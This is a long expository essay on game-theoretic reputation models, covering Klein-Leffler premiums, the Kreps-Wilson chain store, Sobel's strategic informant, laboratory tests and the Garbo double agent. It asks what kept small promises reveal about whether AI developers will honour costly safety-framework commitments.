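# Reputation Models in Which Firms Keep Small Promises and Break Large Ones, and What They Imply for AI Developers

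## Why a reputation can hold a firm to small promises but not to large ones

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Its reputation models describe how a party's past conduct affects what others expect of it, and how the prospect of their reaction affects what it does. Economists developed many of these models around 1980 to explain why people buy goods, lend money and sign contracts when the other side could profit by cheating and no court could cheaply put the matter right. The same models also imply that a party with a spotless record may have good reason to break its next promise if that promise is large enough.

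### The condition for keeping a promise

The simplest case is a firm that promises high quality to buyers who cannot check quality before they pay. In an example from *Reputation and Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 2006), an honest sale gives the seller and the buyer 5 each. If the seller delivers low quality to a trusting buyer, the seller gets 10 and the buyer loses 5. If the buyer stays away, both get nothing. In a single sale, the seller never does worse by choosing low quality, and does better if the buyer buys. The buyer can work this out and stays away, so they miss a trade that would have benefited both.

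Repetition can rescue the trade. Suppose the firm sells every year, and all buyers abandon it for good if it cheats once. Let v be the extra profit that buyers' trust brings the firm each year, and let δ (delta) be the weight the firm puts on next year's money compared with this year's. Cheating today then costs the firm δv next year, δ²v the year after, and so on without end. Call the total S. Since S equals δv plus δ times S again, S = δv/(1 − δ). On the other side of the scale is the temptation, the one-off gain from breaking the promise now. The firm keeps its promise when

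temptation ≤ δv/(1 − δ).

With v = 10 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 9/0.1, or 90. The firm keeps every promise whose temptation is at most 90 and breaks one whose temptation is 91, though its character is the same in both cases. A buyer who had watched it keep a thousand promises with a temptation of 20 each could not tell from them where the limit was.

The limit also falls sharply if the relationship might end or if buyers eventually forgive. Rasmusen shows that a constant yearly chance of the relationship ending works much like extra impatience. If the firm in the example has a 10% chance of closing each year, δ falls to 0.81 and the limit drops from 90 to about 43. If instead the firm is sure to stay open but buyers forgive after five years, the limit drops from 90 to about 37.

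"Large" here means large compared with the business still to come. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, considers a lender who fears that a borrower will run off with the money and so makes every loan smaller. In the basic model this doesn't help, because halving all the loans halves both what the borrower can steal today and the future profit from borrowing honestly. The danger comes from a single decision that is much larger than the rest. Cabral also lets the borrower's returns vary from year to year and finds that trust has to hold in the worst year, not just in an average one. By the same reasoning, a firm with a limit of 90 can be trusted if its temptation is 50 every year, but not if it is usually 10 and occasionally 200.

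### Honest conduct from firms that do not value honesty

This argument does not require some firms to be more honest than others. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, assume that all managers maximise wealth and "place no value on honesty per se". They also assume that no court enforces the promise, and that buyers tell one another about any cheating at no cost, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all.

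Even such perfect gossip cannot keep a firm honest if competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, because an honest firm then earns no profit that it could lose. In the notation above, v is zero, so any temptation exceeds the limit. Buyers who want high quality must therefore pay more than it costs to make, and Klein and Leffler liken this premium to "protection money". In Rasmusen's restatement, if high quality costs c per unit, low quality costs nothing and the interest rate is r, the price must be at least (1 + r)c. At a cost of 100 and an interest rate of 10%, the minimum price is 110. An honest firm then earns 10 a year for ever, which is worth 100 today, the same as the 110 that a cheat would collect at the end of the year.

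Rivals cannot win customers by undercutting this price, because buyers know that a firm charging less would have too little to lose and would cheat. Rivals compete instead by spending money on things that are worthless without loyal customers, such as an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one particular shop. Klein and Leffler compare this spending to collateral, which the firm forfeits if it breaks its word.

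Shapiro (1980) argues that the premium buyers must pay to make a promise believable rises with the quality promised. The working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, became a journal article in 1983. In his model, a firm can "milk" its good name by cutting quality to the lowest level on the market, collecting the high price once and leaving. To prevent this, the premium must equal the interest rate times the difference in cost between the promised quality and the lowest one. If the lowest quality costs 40 to make and the interest rate is 10%, the premium is 6 for a product that costs 100 to make and 16 for one that costs 200.

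Slow detection raises the premium further. If buyers have only an even chance of noticing the true quality in each period, the premium on the middling product doubles from 6 to 12 under Shapiro's formula. A legal minimum standard lowers the premium, because it limits how far a cheating firm can cut quality. With a minimum that costs 70 to meet, the premium falls to 3.

In both models, buyers know the firm's costs, work out how far they can trust it, and trust it no further, so nobody cheats. A large breach requires conditions to differ from those in the models. Buyers may have misjudged the firm's costs or its future, or the temptation may have grown after the firm made its promise. Reputation also fails to keep a firm honest if its closing date is known. Klein and Leffler point out that no premium can secure quality in a firm's last year, when it has no later sales to lose. The firm then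 has no reason to be honest in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

### When the temptation grows after the promise

Rotemberg and Saloner (1984; journal version 1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, study an unspoken promise among rival firms to keep prices high. The logic is the same as for quality. Suppose N firms share the market and each earns a profit of Π this year. A firm that cuts its price slightly takes nearly all the customers and earns about N times Π, so its temptation is about (N − 1)Π. The other firms then compete the price down to cost from that point on, which eliminates the price-cutter's future profits.

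Demand in this model rises and falls at random, so a boom this year doesn't predict demand next year. The punishment for undercutting is therefore the same in good years and bad, while the temptation to undercut grows with current demand. Suppose two firms each expect future collusion to be worth 90. They can charge the full monopoly price as long as it earns each of them no more than 90 this year. In a boom when that price would earn each of them 120, one would undercut the other. Both foresee this, so they preserve the agreement by lowering the price until each earns 90.

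Rotemberg and Saloner point out that price wars in the American railroads of the 1880s and the car industry of the 1950s came when demand was high, and that the price of cement tended to fall when the economy grew. Economists had usually thought that price wars break out in recessions. These are only a few industries, and other forces also move prices over a business cycle, but the evidence suggests that the effect can be strong enough to observe.

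The argument depends heavily on the assumption that a boom does not predict future demand. If high demand today predicts even higher demand tomorrow, the firm has more to lose by cheating, and Klein and Leffler note that a firm with growing demand needs a smaller premium to stay honest. In the example of v = 10 and δ = 0.9, growth in v of 5% a year raises the limit from 90 to about 164, and a decline of 5% a year lowers it to about 62. Rising stakes (the amount a party can gain or lose in one decision) endanger a promise only when the gain from breaking it rises above the future value of trust.

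Coffee contracts offer a cleaner test. A mill often agrees before the harvest to sell its coffee to a foreign buyer, and borrows against that agreement. If the market price then jumps, the mill can gain by selling to someone else when its contract fixes the price, but not when the contract price moves with the market. In *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market*, Blouin and Macchiavello measured price surprises by comparing the market price at the end of each contract with the price implied by futures markets when it was signed. Their data cover 967 loans to 272 mills in 24 countries between 2003 and 2014, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Relationships for Financing in the International Coffee Market*.

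Unexpected price rises led to more defaults on the fixed-price contracts but not on the indexed ones. To exclude mills that could not deliver, Blouin and Macchiavello looked at price rises that came at delivery time, when the mills had already made their production decisions and paid their suppliers. They estimate that about half of defaults were strategic, meaning that the mill chose to default because defaulting was more profitable. This is good evidence that firms break promises when tempted, but it doesn't show whether the defaulting mills were a different sort of business from the ones that delivered, or ordinary mills that happened to face a bigger jump in price.

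### Hidden types, and what a kept promise reveals

The analysis so far assumes that everyone knows what the firm is like. In practice outsiders are unsure, and game theorists represent this doubt by giving each player a type, meaning its true aims and constraints, which only the player knows. The two types that matter most here are the committed type, which keeps its promises no matter how much it loses by doing so, and the opportunist, which keeps a promise only while doing so is in its interest.

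Reputation then means something narrower than it does in everyday speech, namely the probability that others assign to a player being the committed type, given what they have seen. Cabral distinguishes trust, the expectation that someone will *do* something, from reputation, the belief that someone *is* something. Klein and Leffler's buyers, for example, trust a firm they know is an opportunist. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) illustrates the difference with a restaurant. Diners may be unsure of the chef's talent, which is fixed, or of whether the chef bought fresh ingredients tonight, which is a choice, and they are usually unsure of both.

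Observers learn about a firm's type by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose they start out thinking that one firm in five is committed, so their prior probability is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. When they see the firm keep a promise, they multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a committed firm is than an opportunist to act that way. The revised probability is called the posterior.

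If the promise was so easy to keep that every opportunist would have kept it too, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior is still 20%. If keeping it required such a large sacrifice that only one opportunist in ten would have done it, perhaps one with an unusually valuable future to protect, the ratio is 10. The odds then become 10 to 4, and the posterior is 71%.

Game theorists call it pooling when both types act alike, so observers learn nothing from the act, and separating when the types act differently, so observers can tell them apart. Most real conduct falls in between, and observers learn slowly from a long record of nearly uninformative acts. If opportunists independently break one small promise in twenty, ten kept promises in a row raise the probability from 20% to only 29%. The single costly promise raised it far more. Cabral shows that with enough observations buyers eventually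 learn a seller's type for certain, but the proof requires the two types to succeed at different rates. If both types always keep small promises, buyers learn nothing from them, however many are kept.

The problem gets harder when the opportunist knows that others are watching. In Cabral's two-period example, some sellers always deliver a working product, and the rest choose how much effort to make. Those who can choose make an effort in the first period to pass for the reliable kind, and make none in the second. They also try harder the better their reputation is, because they have more to lose. David Kreps and Robert Wilson had modeled the same kind of imitation over more periods in 1982, with a chain store facing a series of rivals.

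### A limit on trust, or an opportunist in disguise

So when a firm breaks a large promise after twenty good years, its record fits two different explanations. Perhaps everyone knew that it was a profit-seeking business and relied on its interest in future trade, but this time the gain from breaking its promise exceeded the value of that trade. Or perhaps people took it for a committed type when it was an opportunist waiting to break a promise at the moment when accumulated trust made doing so most profitable.

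If a firm breaks large promises because it gains more by breaking them than its reputation is worth, the remedy is to change its incentives through faster detection, more collateral, a price that moves with the market, or a legal limit on the worst conduct. Replacing the managers with others who face the same incentives would do little. If the firm is an opportunist that kept small promises to appear trustworthy, outsiders need to learn its type before the stakes rise, by looking for conduct that an opportunist would have lost too much by copying.

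Measures meant to overcome a limit on trust can even make opportunists harder to identify. Suppose stricter monitoring leads nine in ten opportunists to keep the costly promise, up from one in ten. Conduct improves a great deal, but a kept promise now raises observers' estimate of the chance that a firm is not an opportunist only from 20% to 22%.

The two accounts are less distinct in practice than in theory. Managers may care about keeping their word, but only up to a point. If breaking a promise would trouble them as much as losing 30, a firm whose limit would otherwise be 90 has a limit of 120. This is a real difference in character, but promises worth less than 90 would never reveal it, because the firm would keep them either way.

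AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies that tie dangerous capabilities in their models to required safeguards. Some have promised to stop training or deployment if the safeguards are not ready. If a developer has kept the parts of its policy that cost little, how much can we infer about whether it will pause training or withhold a finished model when doing so is very expensive?

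## The chain store: how an opportunist copies a committed player until near the end

In Reinhard Selten's 1978 chain-store game, a chain has shops in several towns, say twenty. In each town, a local trader is thinking of opening a rival shop. The traders decide one after another, and each sees what happened in the earlier towns. If a trader opens a shop, the chain can share the market or start a price war that costs them both money. Traders prefer sharing the market to staying out, and staying out to a price war.

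Selten showed that if everyone reasons perfectly, the chain can't scare off later rivals by fighting the first few. In the twentieth and last town, the chain has nobody left to scare, so it will share the market, and the trader there enters. Nothing the chain does in the nineteenth town can change that, so a price war there would only lose money, and the chain shares that market too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain never fights. Klein and Leffler's problem of a firm's last year follows from the same backward reasoning, though their firm is making a promise rather than a threat.

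Selten thought that a chain would fight early on, which is why economists call the result a paradox. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* the strange implication that a trader who had watched the chain fight nineteen times in a row would still be certain that it would not fight a twentieth. Past conduct can't affect the forecast, because everyone already knows exactly what the chain wants.

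### A small doubt about the incumbent

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, keep Selten's game but remove that certainty. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent (the chain) gets *a*, which is more than 1. If the entrant comes in and the incumbent concedes, the entrant gets *b*, which is between 0 and 1, and the incumbent gets 0. If the incumbent fights, it gets −1 and the entrant gets *b* − 1, which is also negative.

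The incumbent also has a small probability of being "strong", the committed type, which does better by fighting than by conceding even in a single town. The "weak" incumbent is the opportunist, which has the payoffs above and fights only for the sake of later towns. Fighting corresponds to keeping a promise, and conceding to breaking one.

Kreps and Wilson count the entrants down, so that entrant 1 is the last. Write p for the probability that entrant n assigns to the incumbent being strong. In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing plan alone, the players behave as follows:

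- A strong incumbent always fights.
- A weak incumbent concedes to the last entrant. Before that, it fights for certain if p is at least b^(n−1). If p is lower, it fights with probability (1 − b^(n−1))p / ((1 − p)b^(n−1)).
- Entrant n stays out if p is above b^n and enters if p is below b^n. If the two are equal, it stays out with probability 1/a.

After a concession, p drops to zero and stays there. After a fight, p rises to b^(n−1) unless it is already higher.

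The powers of b come from how much each fight raises the belief that the store is committed. An entrant comes in only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most b. By Bayes' rule, the belief after a fight is the old belief divided by the chance of a fight, so a fight that follows such an entry multiplies the belief by at least 1/b. If b is one half, the belief at least doubles each time. A belief that starts at 10% can double three times, to 20%, 40% and 80%, but not a fourth time, because it can't exceed 100%. So at most three entrants can find entry worthwhile and then be fought, however many towns there are.

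### Twenty entrants

Suppose b is 0.5 and there are twenty entrants, who start with a 10% belief that the incumbent is strong. Entrants stay out as long as 0.5^n is below 0.1. This is true up to and including the fourth-from-last entrant, where 0.5^4 is 0.0625, but not for the third-from-last, where 0.5^3 is 0.125.

| Entrants left, including this one | Belief that the incumbent is strong | Chance that a weak incumbent would fight | Overall chance of a fight | Entrant's choice | Belief after a fight |
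|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 5 | 10% | 100% | 100% | stays out | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 78% | 80% | stays out | 12.5% |
| 3 | 10% | 33% | 40% | enters | 25% |
| 2, after one fight | 25% | 33% | 50% | indifferent | 50% |
| 1, after two fights | 50% | 0% | 50% | indifferent | 100% |

The first seventeen entrants stay out even though each sees only a 10% chance that the incumbent is strong. A weak incumbent with many towns ahead of it would also fight, so an entrant would face an 80% or 100% chance of a price war. If a is 2, the weak incumbent collects 34 from these seventeen towns, whereas in Selten's version it would have collected nothing.

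Against the third-from-last entrant, the weak incumbent fights with probability 1/3. If it always fought, a fight would leave the belief that it is strong at 10% and the next entrant would come in anyway, so it would gain nothing by fighting. If it never fought, a single fight would prove that an incumbent was strong and keep out both remaining entrants, so a weak incumbent would gain by fighting. Only a mixture of the two is stable. With a probability of 1/3, a fight raises the belief to 25%, just high enough to make the next entrant indifferent between entering and staying out.

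Even if entrants think there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the incumbent is strong, they stay out until nine of them are left.

### What a fight reveals, and what a concession reveals

While five or more entrants remain, strong and weak incumbents are equally likely to fight (a likelihood ratio of 1). If the first sixteen entrants all came in by mistake and the incumbent fought every one, the seventeenth would still put the chance of a strong incumbent at 10%. When the third-from-last entrant comes in, a strong incumbent is three times as likely to fight as a weak one, so the incumbent's response finally changes that estimate.

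A single concession destroys the incumbent's reputation, which sixteen fights in a row could not raise at all. Only weak incumbents ever concede, so the belief that the incumbent is strong falls to zero, and every later entrant comes in.

This fragility also gives the weak incumbent a reason to fight, because conceding once would cost it the income from all the remaining towns. As Kreps and Wilson put it, "The power of reputation seems to be positively related to its fragility." They admit that they built the game to have this property, which requires that entrants see every response correctly and that the strong type never concede.

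If nobody makes a mistake, the first seventeen potential entrants stay out of the market, so the incumbent keeps a spotless record without having to fight. An outsider who counts the years without a breach could not distinguish this incumbent from one that had fought sixteen price wars, and in this model the outsider would be right to treat them alike.

The likelihood ratio is 1 only if the weak incumbent cares enough about the future. Kreps and Wilson show that if it values next period's income at less than 1/(a + 1) of this period's, or one third when a is 2, it concedes to the first entrant. A single early fight would then prove that the incumbent was strong. So before interpreting a kept promise, an observer needs some idea of how much an opportunist in the same position would have lost by breaking it.

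### Doubts about how a firm decides

Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist could get almost any behaviour out of such a game by choosing the initial doubt cleverly, and they add that game theory does not help with the choice. This is a serious weakness, because the conclusion depends on a 10% or 0.1% belief that has to come from outside the model.

Milgrom and Roberts partly answer it by reaching the same kind of result from a different doubt. In their model, entrants know that any profit-maximising firm would rather share a market than fight over it, but they cannot rule out that the firm instead follows a rule of fighting every rival. Milgrom and Roberts think this doubt is reasonable because a firm consists of many people with their own aims and information, and their joint decisions need not serve any single goal. They also note that the general pattern would be the same if entrants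 suspected various other rules, such as fighting until a fixed number of markets is left and then never again.

In their model, firms differ in how much a fight costs them, and entrants differ in what they could earn elsewhere. Some entrants have such poor alternatives that they enter even when they expect a fight, so a firm may have to decide early on whether to fight. If it fights, entrants learn that its cost of fighting is below some cut-off. When many markets remain to be protected, even firms with high costs fight, so entrants learn little. The cut-off falls as the end approaches, and a fight becomes better evidence that the firm's costs are low.

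Milgrom and Roberts also calculate the maximum number of rivals that would challenge a firm that always fights. Suppose every entrant can earn elsewhere at least 75% of what it would gain from an unopposed entry, and gets nothing if the firm fights. An entrant then comes in only if it thinks the chance of a fight is below 25%, so each fight at least quadruples the belief that the firm always fights. If that belief starts at one in a thousand, the firm will face at most four entries, however many markets it has. The maximum is nine if the belief starts at one in a million, and fourteen if it starts at one in a billion.

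A reputation can deter even an entrant who knows the firm's true preferences. In another of their examples, the first of two entrants knows that the firm has no taste for fighting, but the firm cannot tell whether the second entrant knows it too. Keeping the second entrant out is worth 1 to the firm. Fighting the first costs 0.2 and gives the firm an even chance of doing so. The firm therefore expects to gain 0.3 by fighting, and the first entrant stays away because it can work this out. Selten's backward reasoning requires that everyone know what the firm wants, that everyone know that everyone else knows it, and so on without end.

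Milgrom and Roberts also find that a firm will pay more for a reputation when it can use that reputation more often, either because more markets lie ahead or because those markets come sooner.

### One large job near the end

Every town in the chain-store game is worth the same, so the weak incumbent stops fighting entrants only because few towns remain. A variant with a contractor and twenty clients shows what happens when one late decision is much larger than the rest.

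The clients come one at a time, and each decides whether to hire the contractor. On an ordinary job, the contractor and the client each gain 1 if the work is honest. If the contractor cheats, it gains 2 and the client loses 1. If the client declines, both get nothing. A client therefore hires if it thinks the chance of honest work is at least one half. Suppose clients start out 60% sure that the contractor is the committed type.

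If all twenty jobs are the same size, an opportunist does nineteen honest jobs and cheats the last client. Suppose instead that the seventeenth job is ten times as large, and everyone knows this from the start. Honest work on it earns 10 and cheating earns 20, so cheating earns 10 more. The last three clients can bring in at most 4, from two honest jobs and one final cheat, so an opportunist cheats the seventeenth client.

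The client expects this and hires the contractor anyway, because a 60% chance of gaining 10 outweighs a 40% chance of losing 10. Sixteen honest jobs have not changed the 60%, but an honest seventeenth would raise it to 100%.

How large a job must be for an opportunist to cheat on it depends on when it comes. With three clients to follow, an opportunist cheats on any job more than four times the ordinary size. If the large job came fifth, the fifteen remaining clients would be worth 16 to an opportunist, so it would do a job ten times the ordinary size honestly. Clients can therefore learn a firm's type from a job of that size only if it comes late.

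More suspicious clients avoid the loss. If they start out only 10% sure that the contractor is committed, sixteen honest jobs in a row raise that to at most 12.5%, and the seventeenth client declines. A committed contractor then loses the large job too, because it could not prove itself on small jobs. When the size of each job varies at random, an opportunist must also decide whether to cheat now or wait for a larger job.

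### What people do in the laboratory

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested the theory with a lending game in which one borrower dealt with eight lenders in turn, and each lender could see the borrower's earlier conduct. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the payoffs for one version. A lender earned 40 from a repaid loan, lost 100 on a default and got 10 by not lending, so lending made sense only if the chance of repayment was at least 79%. Most borrowers earned 150 by defaulting, 60 by repaying and 10 if they got no loan. Camerer and Weigelt paid the other borrowers more for repaying than for defaulting, and told the lenders how common such borrowers were: 33% in some sessions and 10% in others.

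After many repetitions, the borrowers who gained by defaulting behaved roughly as the theory predicts. They repaid in the early rounds and defaulted more and more often towards the end, though they repaid more often and for longer than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt suggest that lenders came to the experiment already believing that some people would repay even when defaulting paid better. They call this belief a "homemade" prior and estimate it at 17%. The estimate was about the same whether 33%, 10% or none of the borrowers were honest.

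That agreement is less impressive than it looks. Schmidt notes that the estimates used only the first round in which many borrowers defaulted. When Schmidt fitted several versions of the theory to data from all the rounds, the size of the adjustment needed varied between designs.

Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, ran a six-round version of the game with the same payoffs and got similar results. They then tested the theory harder by reducing what a borrower could gain by defaulting. The theory predicts that lenders should respond by lending less. Late in the game, they should lend just often enough to leave an opportunist indifferent between repaying and defaulting, and when defaulting gains the borrower less, a smaller chance of future loans is enough to offset it. The theory also predicts that borrowers will behave as before. According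 to Schmidt, the data contradicted both predictions, and a homemade prior could not explain the failure.

The experiments therefore support the broad pattern of good conduct followed by late defection much better than the exact equilibrium. People may produce this pattern without reasoning backward from the end of the game. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) used 25,000 observations from 28 sessions to test a model in which one side learns from experience and the other exploits this by "teaching" it what to expect. The model fitted the data modestly better than an equilibrium model.

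In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) ran the entry game itself at Princeton. Each defender faced either four or eight entrants, and entrants knew that one defender in three was committed to fighting. An uncommitted defender earned 300 if the entrant stayed out, 160 for backing down and 70 for fighting. Players played the whole sequence four times.

Theory predicts that with eight entrants the first three all stay out, and that with four entrants about 36% enter in each round as long as the defender has not backed down. But more than 80% of the first entrants in the four-entrant games entered, and entry was about as common at the start of the eight-entrant games. Even after practice, about half of the uncommitted defenders facing eight entrants backed down against the first one, when copying the committed type mattered most. Later on, uncommitted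 defenders made the opposite mistake and kept fighting until the second-to-last round, when a reputation was worth little.

Reputation did matter to the defenders. In separate one-round games, uncommitted defenders fought just 8% of the time, so most of the fighting in the longer games can't have come from enjoying it. Backing down also led to more challenges. Defenders who fought the first entrant earned less in that round but more in later ones.

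These mistakes change what an observer can learn. If committed defenders always fight and half of the uncommitted ones back down at once, an early fight has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the belief from one third to one half, whereas in theory it would have stayed at one third. A fight near the end is weaker evidence than the theory implies, because many uncommitted defenders are still fighting. It is uncertain how far this applies to large organisations. Some of the students who backed down wrote afterwards that they had chosen the option with the most points in each round, and a firm with paid strategists may be less likely to overlook the future.

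### When fighting uses up resources

In all of these games, fighting today does not reduce a player's ability to fight tomorrow. In *Rational Appeasement*, Treisman (2004) objects that this is often false for states. A war shows resolve, but it also uses up soldiers and money that the state may need against its next challenger.

Treisman's model has a central power, such as an empire, and two successive challengers. Fighting a challenger has a fixed cost, and it wins back whatever is at stake only if the power is strong. Suppose this cost is 1 and challengers are 75% sure the power is strong. In one equilibrium, a weak power with unlimited resources would always fight the first challenger when the stakes are between 1 and 3. Above 3, the second challenger has enough to gain that it becomes willing to take the risk, so bluffing works less well. A weak power that still tries to bluff would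 then fight only half the time when the stakes are 6, and a quarter of the time when they are 12.

Now suppose that one fight halves what a strong power can win in the next. Then there is no longer an equilibrium in which a weak power always fights. If the stakes are below 2, not even a strong power would find a second fight worthwhile, and if they are higher, the second challenger would rather take on a weakened opponent than give in. For stakes between 1 and 3, there is instead an equilibrium in which strong and weak powers both concede to the first challenger, and the second does not challenge because it would face a power at full strength.

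Treisman argues that Britain slowed the break-up of its empire by making selective concessions, while Spain under Philip IV sped up its decline by fighting to show resolve regardless of the consequences. These cases illustrate the model rather than test it, since historians could give many other reasons for either outcome.

In the model, a concession has a likelihood ratio of 1 when a strong power would also have conceded, just as a fight does early in the chain-store game. Observers therefore can't use it to tell which type of player they face, or to predict what the same power would do if the stakes or costs were different. One lapse exposes an opportunist only if a committed player would have held firm in the same situation.

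## Informants who tell the truth until a lie is worth most

An informant's reports differ in importance, unlike the towns in the chain-store game, so an informant who means to deceive can choose which one to lie about. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies when such an informant benefits more from continuing to build trust and when from exploiting it with a lie.

### Friend or enemy

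In Sobel's model, a receiver makes a series of decisions, some much more important than others. Before each decision, a sender who knows the facts sends a report. Reports cost nothing to send, and no contract requires them to be true. The sender may be a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The receiver can't tell which, but after each decision it learns whether the report was true.

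The friend always tells the truth and corresponds to the committed type. The enemy is an extreme opportunist. The contractor with twenty clients earned something from every honest job, whereas the enemy harms itself whenever it gives the receiver useful information. It tells the truth only so that the receiver will believe a later lie. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, mention spies as an example and describe such partnerships as lasting "until someone cashes in".

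A simple set of payoffs shows when an enemy sender will lie. Let x be the importance of today's issue. If the receiver acts on a true report, it gains x and the enemy loses x. If it acts on a false one, the payoffs are reversed. If it ignores the report, both get nothing. A friend never lies, so a single lie proves that the sender is an enemy, and the receiver ignores all of the sender's later reports.

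Let V be the most that the enemy can still gain from later issues if the receiver hasn't yet caught it lying. An enemy that lies today gets x now and nothing later. An enemy that tells the truth loses x now and can gain V later. So it lies when x is greater than V − x, or

2x > V.

The left-hand side is the enemy's gain from lying. It is twice the importance of the issue because the enemy wins x by lying and also avoids the loss of x from telling the truth. The right-hand side is the value of being believed later.

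Suppose there are four minor issues worth 1 each, followed by a major one worth 10, and the receiver acts on every report until it catches a lie. No reports follow the major issue, so the enemy lies about it and gains 10. On the fourth issue V is therefore 10, and the enemy would lie only if the issue were worth more than 5. It tells the truth instead and loses 1. The same reasoning gives cut-offs of 4.5 for the third issue, 4 for the second and 3.5 for the first. The enemy therefore tells the truth four times, then lies, and ends up with 6, whereas it would have gained only 1 by lying about the first issue.

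An enemy would lie about an issue worth 4 if it came first, but tell the truth about it if it came fourth, just before the major one. An enemy may therefore be honest about a fairly important matter only because a more important one is coming soon.

An enemy will wait only so long to lie. If more than nine minor issues came before the major one, the enemy would lose nearly as much by telling the truth about all of them as it could gain from the final lie, and would do better to lie at once. A long record of true reports is good evidence of friendship if the reports were useful to the receiver and no much larger issue is still to come.

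### A receiver that expects the lie

A receiver that understands all this may still act on the major report. If it is 60% sure that the sender is a friend, it expects to gain by doing so, just as the contractor's clients did. But suppose it starts out only 20% sure. If every enemy told the truth about all four minor issues, the receiver would still be only 20% sure and would ignore the major report. As with the weak incumbent late in the chain-store game, only a mixture is stable, and some enemies lie early. The equilibrium is as follows:

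| Issue | Importance | Belief that the sender is a friend | Chance that an enemy lies | Overall chance of a lie | Chance that the receiver acts | Belief after a true report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 62.5% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 1 | 40% | 33% | 20% | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 40% | 100% |

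A quarter of enemies reach the major issue with a clean record. Enemies were four times as common as friends at the start, so a sender with a clean record is now equally likely to be a friend or an enemy.

The receiver acts on the major report only 40% of the time. If it acted more often, no enemy would lie early, and the receiver could learn nothing from a clean record. If the major issue were worth 20, the receiver would act on the report only 20% of the time. This caution also hurts the friend, because the receiver usually ignores the friend's true report on the major issue.

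The first two true reports raise the receiver's belief that the informant is a friend from 20% to 50%. The next two don't raise it, even though an enemy gives up just as much by making them. This is because an enemy that has already given up this much to build its reputation will certainly wait until the major issue to lie.

A receiver can sometimes do better by not unmasking an enemy early. In the informant example it would gain from knowing the sender's type, since it could expect 2.8 over the five issues, compared with 1.1 in the equilibrium above. But Salonen and Wiberg give an example in which ignorance is better. A board must fill a post for five terms. A dull candidate is worth 0.5 a term. An abler one is worth 1 if he follows the board's preferred policy and nothing if he follows his own, and the board thinks there is a two-thirds chance that he privately prefers his own.

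The job pays well enough that even this disloyal type follows the board's policy for the first three terms, and half the time in the fourth. The board's expected total payoff is about 4.2, compared with 3.3 if it knew his type from the start and so hired him only if he was loyal. The examples differ because the board and the disloyal candidate both gain from his good conduct, while an enemy and its receiver have no interests in common. A firm and its customers are more like the board and the candidate, so a good record can be valuable to customers even if the firm is an opportunist.

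Sobel's conclusion that one lie exposes an enemy depends on the friend always telling the truth. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, point out that Stephen Morris dropped this assumption in 2001. Morris found that a friend may hold back the truth at first to avoid being mistaken for an enemy and disbelieved later. An unhelpful early report is then weaker evidence of bad intentions. A receiver that can choose the order of the issues could raise the stakes gradually, to test the sender before relying on it for anything important.

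### How well people anticipate the lie

Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, tested a game of this kind in Paris. Each pair of players went through twenty rounds of reports, and one round counted more than the others. In the standard version this was the fifth round, and it counted five times as much. One sender in five was a machine that always sent true reports. The rest were people, mostly students, who earned more the more they misled the receiver. The receiver chose how closely to follow each report and then learned whether it was true.

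Of the human senders, 28% told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth, compared with about 14% in equilibrium. They earned an average of 361 points over the first five rounds, while those who lied sooner earned 292. In equilibrium the two plans would have earned the same, so the receivers were too trusting in the fifth round, when a lie was worth most.

Among receivers who had seen four true reports, 57% followed each report more closely than the one before, including in the key round. Only 24% grew more trusting at first and then turned cautious in the key round. The cautious ones earned about 13% more.

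Ettinger and Jehiel explain this by a plausible mistake: receivers knew how often people lied on average but overlooked when they lied. The experimenters had told them that human senders lied about half the time. A receiver who assumes that each human report is equally likely to be true or false will think a human has only a 1 in 16 chance of telling the truth four times in a row, and will conclude that a sender with four true reports has an 80% chance of being a machine. In fact, out of every 100 senders, 20 were machines and about 22 were people who told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth round.

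The design probably made this mistake more likely. In the standard version, nobody told the receivers that the senders profited from misleading them, and the computer required each human sender to tell between nine and eleven lies over the twenty rounds. In other sessions, where the receivers knew what the senders wanted, waiting to lie still helped senders the first two times they played the whole game but had no clear advantage from the third time on. Doubling the weight of the key round should have made the tactic more common, but only 19% of senders used it. Perhaps receivers are also more wary when a round matters more.

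### Garbo and the Normandy landings

The best-known informant of this kind is Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard who worked for MI5, Britain's security service, under the code name Garbo. In 1941 he persuaded German intelligence in Madrid that he was a Nazi sympathiser on his way to London. He moved to Lisbon instead and made up reports using library books. The British brought him to London in April 1942. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, he and his case officer, Tomás Harris, then invented 27 sub-agents and wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words each. From the beginning, MI5 wanted the Germans to trust him enough for the Allies to use him in a military deception.

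Before the Allies landed in North Africa in November 1942, Garbo wrote to the Germans that one of his agents had seen a convoy in Mediterranean camouflage leave the Clyde. The report was accurate and postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 had timed the letter to arrive too late. The Germans replied that they were sorry about the delay but that his latest reports were "magnificent".

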